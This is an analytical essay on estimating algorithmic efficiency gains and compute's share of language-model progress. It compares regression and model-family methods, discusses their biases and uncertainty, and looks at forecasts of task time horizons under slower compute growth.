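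Using more compute to answer questions raises benchmark scores without adding to training compute. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 14 points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, with the same training. If researchers record a model's best score but only its training compute, they attribute the gain from longer reasoning to efficiency. Newer models reason for longer than most older ones, so this too makes efficiency look better.

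### When compute predicts benchmark scores

Compute is a good predictor of scores among models that share the same methods and data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 publicly available models from 21 families. They first reduced the models' benchmark results to a few scores, each a weighted combination of the benchmarks. The first, a measure of general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. They then compared each capability score S with training compute C:

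S = θ log C + ν

Within most families the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² above 0.9. For a single family, this is weaker evidence of a linear trend than it seems, because families are small. Suppose a family's score rises by one point with the first tenfold increase in compute and by two points with the second. A straight line through the three scores has an R² of 0.96, even though the second increase had twice the effect. The evidence is stronger when the same pattern appears across many families, as it does here.

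The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families, so two models with equal compute can have very different scores. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the capability scores in place of compute. They accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, that is, on tasks that take many steps, from the benchmark results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. The method works well for forecasting one test from others, but it can't show what caused the improvement.

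A line fitted to one family of models can sometimes predict the scores of models outside it. In the newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted benchmark scores to compute for Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, as tmychow assumes, its scores rose by at least as much as the Llama line predicts. This suggests that more pre-training still helped. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from compute, because OpenAI also had two years between the models to improve its methods.

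### GPT-5 and the gap between the largest and best models

GPT-5 is the clearest case of scores rising while final-run compute fell. It scored about 0.55 units higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, a year's worth of progress in about six months, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

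Epoch AI's explanation is that new post-training methods offered a much better return than more pre-training. It illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had while competitors were gaining ground.

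In the accounting model, lower compute means the remainder b rose by more than the entire gain in capability. But that remainder includes much of what the usual compute figure leaves out, such as the compute GPT-5 uses to reason before it answers. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So although GPT-5 shows that a better model doesn't need a larger final training run, OpenAI may not have needed less compute to build it.

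In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best-performing models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5× a year over that period would have meant a 56-fold increase. The largest models followed that trend, but some of them, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

The compute growth rate makes a large difference to how progress is divided between compute and algorithms. In the accounting model's invented example, progress is 10 points a year and the compute slope is 4. If compute grows 5× a year, the annual efficiency gain is 2.4×. If compute grows 1.55× a year, which triples it in two and a half years, the gain is 7.9×. Researchers who combine the scores of the best models with the compute trend of the largest ones will therefore credit compute with too much of the progress.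 The lower growth rate is itself uncertain, because several of the compute estimates behind it are imprecise.

The 2024 acceleration is another reason to treat compute and benchmark trends separately. Frontier scores on the Epoch index began to rise nearly twice as fast, while the compute of the largest runs kept growing at about its old rate and that of the best models grew more slowly. As with Anthropic's later acceleration, the faster progress probably came from something other than final-run compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

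Epoch AI expected the pause in compute growth to be temporary because post-training would soon require larger budgets. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction remains untested because there is no compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Compute growth may not continue at 5× a year. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall to about 3.6× a year. Chip supply is another constraint, because the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* says leading developers can outpace this for now by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but their share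 could stop growing within a few years.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)
growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^φ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. More experiments make efficiency grow faster, while the A^φ in the denominator represents ideas getting harder to find. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^φ grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/φ times that of E.

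The next assumption is that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, g. This gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/φ) × g

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in training compute. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving growth of 4× a year gives 2× a year. Because g multiplies everything on the right, halving compute growth also halves the growth of time horizons.

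Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 from two model families, so a tenfold increase in training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. That estimate, combined with METR's trend and compute records, implies an annual efficiency gain of about 3.5×, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported by The Information, and holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that. In these plans, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. A 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month is delayed by seven years. The delay is greater for longer horizons and higher success rates because models reach them later, when growth is slow. If each increase in compute also has a smaller effect than the last, for which the model families provide weak evidence, the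 delay to a one-week 50% horizon grows from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates are already out of date because it starts from METR's seven-month doubling time. A one-month horizon is about 167 working hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about 40 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to one month in spring 2027, before the planned slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only horizons longer than a month.

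The size of the slowdown depends mainly on the assumption that experimental compute alone drives efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers contribute to efficiency too and their number keeps growing 1.6× a year. The lower rows of the table show what happens if efficiency instead improves at a fixed rate regardless of compute, starting from compute growth of 5× a year.

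| What drives efficiency | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves | Fall if compute growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% | 100% |
| Experimental compute and researchers | 45% | 90% |
| Fixed gain of 3.5× a year | 28% | 56% |
| Fixed gain of 10× a year | 21% | 41% |

Halving compute growth would therefore lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months under the first assumption but to less than 10 months under the third. The historical trends don't show which assumption is right because compute, efficiency and time horizons all grew together.

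Recent data fit the first assumption poorly. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew about 1.8× from 2024 to 2025, and because chips got cheaper, the computing power it bought grew perhaps 2.7×. At that rate, the model would predict horizon growth of less than 3× a year, but on METR's newer suite horizons have grown 17× a year since 2024. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's spending against the whole frontier, and reasoning models may have caused a one-time jump.

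AI systems that do research could further weaken the link between compute and progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress no longer depends on more compute. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. They also thought AI would substantially automate AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and horizons now appear to have reached that length. METR's judgment that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration also suggests that AI could weaken the link.

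But efficiency may depend on compute for a reason the model leaves out. Ho argues that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few improvements whose benefits grow as training runs get larger. Slower growth in training compute would then reduce the measured efficiency gain even if researchers, human or AI, kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

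## Regressions on historical models

Compute records show how much computation went into past models, but not how those models would have performed with other methods. A regression can estimate this by fitting a formula that relates the performance of many past models to their compute and release date. If newer models outperform older ones that used as much compute, the regression attributes the difference to better methods.

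### A scaling law that changes over time

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, introduced the method for image classifiers. An earlier approach picked one level of accuracy and tracked how little compute new models needed to reach it, but the answer depends heavily on the level. By Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the compute requirement halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for a target of 88%. A regression uses models at all levels together. Their formula for accuracy P on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, is

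P = σ(u) × σ(v)
u = a₀ + a_t × (year − 2012) + a_c × log(compute)
v = b₀ + b_t × (year − 2012) + b_d × log(number of training images)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index, u is effective compute, and v is effective data. The formula multiplies the two curves, so a shortage of either effective compute or effective data keeps accuracy low. The constants a₀ and b₀ set the starting levels. The slopes a_c and b_d give the benefit of more compute and more images, while a_t and b_t give the benefit of one more year of better methods with compute and data unchanged.

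In the regression, a_c is the coefficient on the natural log of compute and a_t is the coefficient on time in years. A year of better methods has the same effect as raising log compute by a_t/a_c, so the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halves every 12 × ln 2 × a_c/a_t months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a_c at 0.154 and a_t at 0.159, which gives a halving time of 8.1 months. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear improvement in how well models used data.

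Even this short formula was hard to fit. Very different sets of parameter values often matched the data about equally well, and in 2–5% of resamples the fit switched from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu reduced the problem by penalising large parameter values.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the method to text. (Ho is also the first author of the later Rosetta Stone paper.) They collected results from 2012 to 2023 on three text datasets: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the necessary information, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. The formula is the scaling law with parameters N and data D, except that the efficiency of each now grows exponentially:

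L = A/(N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D × t))^β

L is the loss and t is the years since a reference date. A and B set the size of the two terms for each text dataset, and α and β set how quickly returns to larger models and more data diminish. The new elements are g_N and g_D, the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If g_D is 0.69, half as many tokens have the same effect after a year. Ho and colleagues dropped the scaling law's constant E because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data.

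Training compute is roughly 6ND, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D. In the best fit, g_N is about 0.06 and g_D is about 0.90, which gives an efficiency gain of 2.6× a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The median halving time across resamples is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to gains of 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Ho and colleagues summarise this as a halving about every 8 months.

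They also added a term for the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, and estimated that using it was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute (3.3 to 46 times). That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate they estimated.

### Dividing the gains between compute and methods

When compute and methods reinforce each other, the credit each receives depends on the order in which one adds them. Suppose a regression gives these scores:

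| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 20 | 30 |
| New compute | 50 | 80 |

The total gain is 60 points. If compute comes first, it adds 30 points and methods add the other 30. If methods come first, they add 10 and compute adds 50. A Shapley division, a technique from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders, which gives compute 40 points (67%) and methods 20 (33%). With three factors, there are six orders to average.

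This makes the division independent of the order, but it still relies on two scores that the regression predicted for models nobody built. Only the 20 and the 80 belong to real models. If the regression had predicted 70 instead of 50 for new compute with old methods, compute's share would have been 83%.

Ho and colleagues applied the division to pairs of well-known models. RNNs and LSTMs are types of neural network that came before the transformer.

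| Comparison | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

Their main finding is that compute accounts for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%. This range matches the spread across the pairs within one fitted formula. It is not a margin of error, and it excludes uncertainty about the formula itself. The low share for algorithms in the last row is unsurprising, because algorithms had only about a year to improve while developers greatly increased the size of their models and datasets.

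The same study also divides progress in a way that gives methods a larger share. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, methods supplied 42% of the growth in effective compute. This share measures growth in effective compute, whereas the Shapley shares measure improvements in predicted performance between particular models. Ho and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold figure with caution because no models in their dataset directly show a gain even half as large.

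### How the choice of formula moves the shares

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their model by predicting each result from a fit to all the others. Many versions did almost equally well. The average squared error was 0.0486 for the version they preferred and 0.0485 for the best one. The table shows halving times for several alternatives. Its last column gives the share of effective compute growth due to methods under each one if actual compute doubled every six months, the rate Ho and colleagues use.

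| Version | Halving time (months) | 95% interval | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | 42% |
| With the constant E included | 8.8 | 4.2–18.7 | 41% |
| Allowing for similarity among models from one paper | 8.1 | 2.9–13.8 | 43% |
| Counting repeated passes over the data, assuming one pass where unknown | 9.1 | 4.8–16.9 | 40% |
| Counting repeated passes, leaving out models where unknown | 3.5 | 1.4–20.9 | 63% |
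| Ten best-predicting versions combined | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 | 43% |

Most of the central estimates are close together, which is some evidence that the result is robust. But the interval for the ten best versions allows methods' share of progress to be anywhere from 25% to 80%. The largest change in the table comes from leaving out about 90 models whose number of passes is unknown, instead of assuming one pass. This cuts the halving time by more than half.

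The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give a halving time of 6.1 months for their preferred model, and the headline interval widens from 5–14 months to 2–22 months. The share of progress attributed to methods rises from 25% to 33% for the progress from the 2012 RNN to GPT-2, and from 19% to 24% for the progress to GPT-3.

The data also can't show whether methods made better use of parameters or of data. The model's error is 0.0487 when only data efficiency can improve, 0.0493 when only parameter efficiency can, and 0.063 when neither can. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that efficiency improved than of which kind improved. When resampling raises one of the two efficiency growth rates, it tends to lower the other, so their combined effect is far more stable than either alone.

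A simpler formula that replaced parameters and data with total compute did much worse, raising the error to about 0.72 and producing halving times of one to five months. That formula treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. Ho and colleagues rejected it because the balance between parameters and data varied greatly among the models they studied.

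### Why the data hardly separate the two causes

Developers trained larger models and improved their methods in the same years. Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 study lists this overlap as one of the study's main limitations. The invented dataset below has one model per year, each trained with roughly ten times the compute of the previous one. Formula A gives 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 3 points for each year of better methods. Formula B swaps the two numbers.

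| Year | Log₁₀ of compute | Actual score | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 18 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 31 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.7 |

The squared errors add up to 6.16 for both formulas, and both imply progress of about 10 points a year. But compute accounts for about 70% of that progress in formula A and 30% in formula B. The annual efficiency gain is 10^(3/7), or 2.7×, in A and 10^(7/3), or 215×, in B. As long as compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the two formulas give the same forecasts. If compute stopped growing, progress would fall to 3 points a year under A and 7 under B.

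The standard error of the compute slope is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between log compute and release date. In this example r is 0.998, so the standard error is about 16 times what it would be if compute and date were uncorrelated. Estimates of the total rate of progress don't have this problem, because they require only scores and dates.

A single model with an unusual amount of compute for its year could show which formula is right. If someone in year 4 trained a model with the compute typical of year 1 (a log of 1), formula A would predict a score of 19 and formula B a score of 31. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the computer vision paper, also says that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help a great deal with real data. Researchers can't easily get this evidence by training such models themselves,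 because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, and developers have little reason to perfect methods for small amounts of compute.

Real datasets are less extreme than the invented one, because some groups train small models in the same year that others train large ones. But these groups may also differ in skill, so the models that help separate compute from time introduce a new source of error. This is the selection problem that Whitfill describes, in which developers choose their compute in light of how good their methods are. For a version of the formula with only the data term, he shows that the regression estimates

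β × (1 + c/v)

instead of the true β. Here c is the covariance between log data and a developer's advantage over the average methods of its time, and v is the variance of log data that remains after removing its trend over time. If nearly all models follow the trend, v is small and even slight selection produces a large error.

To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with true efficiency growth set to 45% a year. The regression estimated growth of 16.5% when the correlation between data and developers' advantages was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how widely he assumed developers' methods vary, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure the actual error.

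Whitfill also compared the regression with controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed. The experiments give a β of about 0.37, while the regression gives 0.04. Because the efficiency growth rate has β in its denominator, he suggests as a first pass that the regression overstates the rate by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated gain in data efficiency from 2.5× a year to 1.1×.

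That correction is probably too simple, because refitting the formula with a larger β would also change the time term, which the correction holds fixed. Whitfill himself says the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data, most of which used less than 10²² FLOP. Still, a ninefold difference in a central parameter is a serious reason to doubt the narrower intervals.

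### Adding differences between developers

Mertens and colleagues address part of the selection problem by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They regress the log-odds of a model's score on training compute, three release periods and the developer, and treat the remaining variation as specific to the model.

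They found that Microsoft's models needed about 60 times less compute than small developers' models to perform as well, while DeepSeek's needed only 2.3 times less. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from uncounted compute used to generate synthetic training data. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives Microsoft's Phi models as an example of training on such data.

The differences in efficiency within companies are almost as large. After accounting for period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Including a fixed level of efficiency for each developer can't remove this variation, so the estimates can still be biased if companies give more compute to their most promising projects.

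Efficiency gains shared by all developers totaled 7.5× between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, that is about 3.5× a year, close to the 2024 study's estimate. But the coefficients for the second and third periods are nearly equal, so essentially all of the measured gain came before mid-2024.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted their equation to smaller groups of models. The last column below follows from their published coefficients:

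| Models included | Number | Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

The 2.2× and 1.7× gains are not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The 51× gain comes mainly from the low compute slope. Performance at fixed compute rose by similar amounts, 0.80 for the larger models and 0.69 for all models, but a given rise is equivalent to a far larger multiple of compute when the slope is low.

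Errors in the compute figures may contribute to the low slope. Random errors in an explanatory variable pull its estimated slope towards zero, because part of the recorded variation has no effect on performance. If the errors have as much variance as the true differences in log compute between otherwise comparable models, the estimated slope falls by half. The regression then underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates efficiency gains. These errors matter most for large proprietary models, whose developers rarely publish their compute.

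### Differences between models and progress over time

Mertens and colleagues report that higher compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Across all models, developers' methods account for another 14% and shared progress for a few per cent, while nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Among major developers, compute explains 45%.

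A factor can explain little of the variation between models and still cause much of the progress over time. Suppose efficiency improves 3× a year, equally for all developers, so that after two years the newest models are nine times as efficient as the oldest. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Given that spread, the efficiency improvement would produce about a twelfth as much variation in scores as compute does. But if frontier compute grew 5× a year over the same period, efficiency would account for 41% of the growth in effective compute.

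The 80–90% figure measures something different from either of these. Mertens and colleagues calculated how much each part of the regression contributed to the performance of the best model in the first period and the best model in the last. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the level of compute from which one starts counting. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but starting at 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

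For progress over time, the change from one model to the other is more informative, and it doesn't depend on a starting point:

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 |
| Effects specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. But this conclusion relies on a doubtful compute figure. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's chip and training-time figures imply between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the slope stayed the same, using that range would reduce the contribution of compute to between 1.6 and 2.3 points.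 The puzzling −1.3 would shrink by a little under half at the top of the range and disappear at the bottom.

Compute would still be the largest single factor, and it remained so when Mertens and colleagues left out all the estimates from that website. Their main analysis excludes reasoning models, though, and frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute when they included the ten they had removed. The result therefore describes the period of growing pre-training runs better than the period that followed.

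Methods matter more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. More compute can't explain this progress, because the later model used less. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the reduction. The two findings are compatible, since a developer can use better methods either to push the frontier or to match an old result with less compute.

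### Anson Ho's reassessment in 2026

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho revisits the assumptions behind his 2024 study. The formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods and data at any given time. Ho calls this clearly false and describes Whitfill's criticism as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He concludes that relaxing assumptions like this could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

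Ho now gives the 2024 result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data. Whitfill had also found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed the numbers little. Small changes to the fitting procedure had more effect on the type of efficiency, sometimes moving most of the gain from data to parameters, but the overall gain was much more stable. Across all the pre-training studies Ho compares, the intervals run from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

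Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, which that study left out. If training compute grows 5× a year, efficiency would account for 30% of the growth in effective compute at the bottom of his interval, 59% at his central guess and 71% at the top. This share varies much less than the yearly factor, but it is still too uncertain to show whether compute or efficiency contributes more.

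Ho also questions whether a steady stream of new algorithms could produce such rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10× a year implies a nearly million-fold gain. He doesn't think their designs differ enough to explain that, so he suggests better data and scale-dependent improvements instead. The 2024 study tested versions in which the scaling exponents α and β change over time, and found almost no effect. But about 80% of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so the test is weak evidence about models trained with thousands of times more compute.

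## Estimating the effect of compute from families of similar models

It is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods with regressions on historical models, because compute grew in the same years that methods improved. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes a model's compute without changing the quality of its methods. Comparing models within a family comes close to this, because they differ in compute but share their algorithms and data.

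### Estimating k first and b afterwards

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues plot each family's capability scores against the logarithm of training compute and take the slope of the line as k. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. For LLaMA, k is 0.18, so ten times as much compute raises the score by 0.18 × 2.3, or about 0.41 units. That equals nine months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. The average k of the three families is 0.168.

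They then use this average as k for every model with a compute estimate. Subtracting k log F from a model's capability leaves b, the part of the score that compute doesn't explain. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The annual efficiency gain is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 illustrate the second step. They score 1.60 and 2.65, and GPT-5 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Tripling compute adds 0.18 units, so at least 0.87 of the 1.05-unit difference came from factors other than training compute. Over the 29 months between the two releases, that is at least 0.36 units a year, equivalent to an efficiency gain of more than 8× a year. This gain includes the effect of GPT-5's reasoning before it answers.

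### Why the three families disagree

The size of the gain depends heavily on which family is used to estimate k. The last column shows the best b at each date, rather than the b of the most capable models.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Gain among the most capable models | Gain among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× (2–10×) | 8× (6–10×) |
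| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× (1–10×) | 4× (3–6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× (7–50×) | 30× (20–40×) |

The value of 0.40 for LLaMA 3.1 is probably an error. With a k of 0.12, that value would give a gain of 28×, but the midpoint of its interval, 0.365, gives the published 20×.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, whose low slope produces by far the largest gain. They keep it because they have no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the average k would be 0.19 and the gain would be between 4× and 5×.

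Distillation could produce a slope this flat, because small distilled models score higher than their recorded compute would predict, but Ho and colleagues know of no sign that Meta used it. Another possible explanation is that additional compute helps less at larger scales. LLaMA 3.1 includes much larger training runs than the two older families, and Mertens and colleagues also found a lower compute slope among larger models. If compute does help less at larger scales, 0.12 would be the best guide to today's frontier models, and 6× would be too low.

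Chance alone may explain the difference. Each family has only four models, so the slope of its fitted line is imprecise even when the line fits well. If LLaMA's four points gave an R² of 0.99, the 95% interval for its slope would still run from about 0.12 to 0.24. The intervals in the table leave out this uncertainty because Ho and colleagues calculate them from the scatter of b around its trend, treating k as known.

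Averaging across the three families doesn't reduce the uncertainty much. Even if they were a random sample of training recipes, the 95% interval for the average k would run from about 0.06 to 0.27. They aren't a random sample, because all three come from one developer and predate reasoning models, yet the method applies their slope to models such as o3 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50× a year across families. Epoch AI's summary for general readers mentions only the central figure of about 6×.

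### A second estimate from model families

Whitfill and colleagues took the same approach but used time horizons instead of capability scores. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. After accounting for those levels, compute explained 91% of the remaining variation.

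Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the line flattened at the top because of how Meta built the Llama 3.1 family. Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, so the smallest model had far more data for its size than the largest. A developer who wanted the best model from a given amount of compute would increase size and data together. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to a published scaling law. This raised the share explained to 95%. Letting the slope fall as compute grows raised it to 97%, but this is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

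They estimate that a 1% rise in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. In the Rosetta Stone formula, one unit of capability adds 3.69 to the logarithm of the horizon, so in capability units k is 0.454/3.69, or about 0.12. This matches the Llama 3.1 result, but the two are hardly independent, since Llama 3.1 is one of the two families they used.

Yet Whitfill and colleagues estimated an efficiency gain of 3.5× a year, while the estimate from LLaMA 3.1 was 20×. The main reason is that they used a slower pace of progress. METR's original trend goes back to 2019, and its doubling time of seven months equals only about 0.32 capability units a year. With a pace of 0.55 units and compute growth of 5× a year, Whitfill and colleagues' slope would give an efficiency gain of about 17×. The two estimates therefore agree closely on the effect of compute but differ fivefold on efficiency, mainly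 because they cover different periods.

The two studies also disagree about whether to treat Qwen 2.5 as a distilled family. Whitfill and colleagues say distillation played only a minimal part in it, while Ho and colleagues include it only in the version of their analysis that allows distilled models.

### Other choices on nearly the same data

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain in several other ways. The regression slope in the table is calculated from the published gain and time trend.

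| Choice | k | Annual efficiency gain | Likely error in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.168 | 6× (1–50×) | Either direction |
| Most efficient models instead of most capable | 0.168 | 9× (3–40×) | Too high |
| Distilled models included | 0.163 | 5× | Too high |
| k from all models, most capable models | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5×) | Too low |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 0.22 | 3.5× (2.6–4.8×) | Probably too low |
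| Ordinary regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 20× (7–40×) | Probably too high |

The figure of 9× comes from following the models with the highest b at each date, which Ho and colleagues call the frontier of algorithmic quality. This is partly a different question, because a small model can use compute very well without being among the most capable. But the method also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. If a compute estimate is three times too low, the model's b rises by 0.18 units, as much as seven months of real improvement, so the model is likely to look like a record. Large errors also become more likely as the number of models grows. The newest models have some of the least certain compute estimates, which probably makes the trend too steep.

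Including distilled models should also raise the estimate, because their uncounted compute raises b and flattens the slope within their family. The estimate instead fell slightly, from 6× to 5×, but the yearly rise in b in this version has an interval from 0.0 to 0.5, so a difference that small means little. In his later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast gains, which makes him doubt that these two sources fully explain the gains.

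Estimating k from all models at once provides far more data, but it attributes to compute some of the progress that came from better methods. In the extreme case where every model was exactly on the frontier trend, capability would rise by 0.55 units while the logarithm of compute rose by 1.61, giving a slope of 0.34. All progress would then be attributed to compute, and the estimated efficiency gain would be 1×. The actual slope of 0.22 is well below 0.34 because developers release many small models alongside the large ones. It is probably still too high, which makes the estimated gains of 2.7× and 3.5× too low. The 3.5× estimate follows the most efficient models, which raises it and may cancel part of the error.

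The ordinary regression adds release date as a second explanatory variable, and its compute slope drops to about 0.12. Like the regressions on historical models, it can't precisely separate the effect of compute from that of release date, and errors in the compute figures inflate its estimate of the efficiency gain. Selection can bias the estimate in either direction, but small recent models with uncounted synthetic data or distillation would make it too high. The 20× estimate is therefore more likely too high than too low, though nobody has measured the net bias.

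The 95% interval for the ordinary regression starts at 7×, above the intervals for the two versions with k from all models, which end at 4.8× and 6.5×. Each interval shows only how much the estimate could vary by chance if its method were right, and the choice of method causes the larger error. The narrowest interval in the table, 2.6× to 4.8×, comes from a method with a known bias. It is narrow because the method uses more models, which doesn't remove the bias.

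The family-based slope of 0.168 is about halfway between 0.12 and 0.22. One of the last two slopes is probably too low and the other too high, so this modestly supports the central estimate. The support would be stronger if the family results were not spread over most of the same range.

### If better methods change the slope

All these estimates assume that better methods leave k unchanged, and even a slight change would matter. Suppose the old methods have a k of 0.15 and the new ones a k of 0.17, and both perform equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. To match a new model trained with 10²² FLOP, the old methods would need 1.4 times as much compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP they would need 3.4 times as much.

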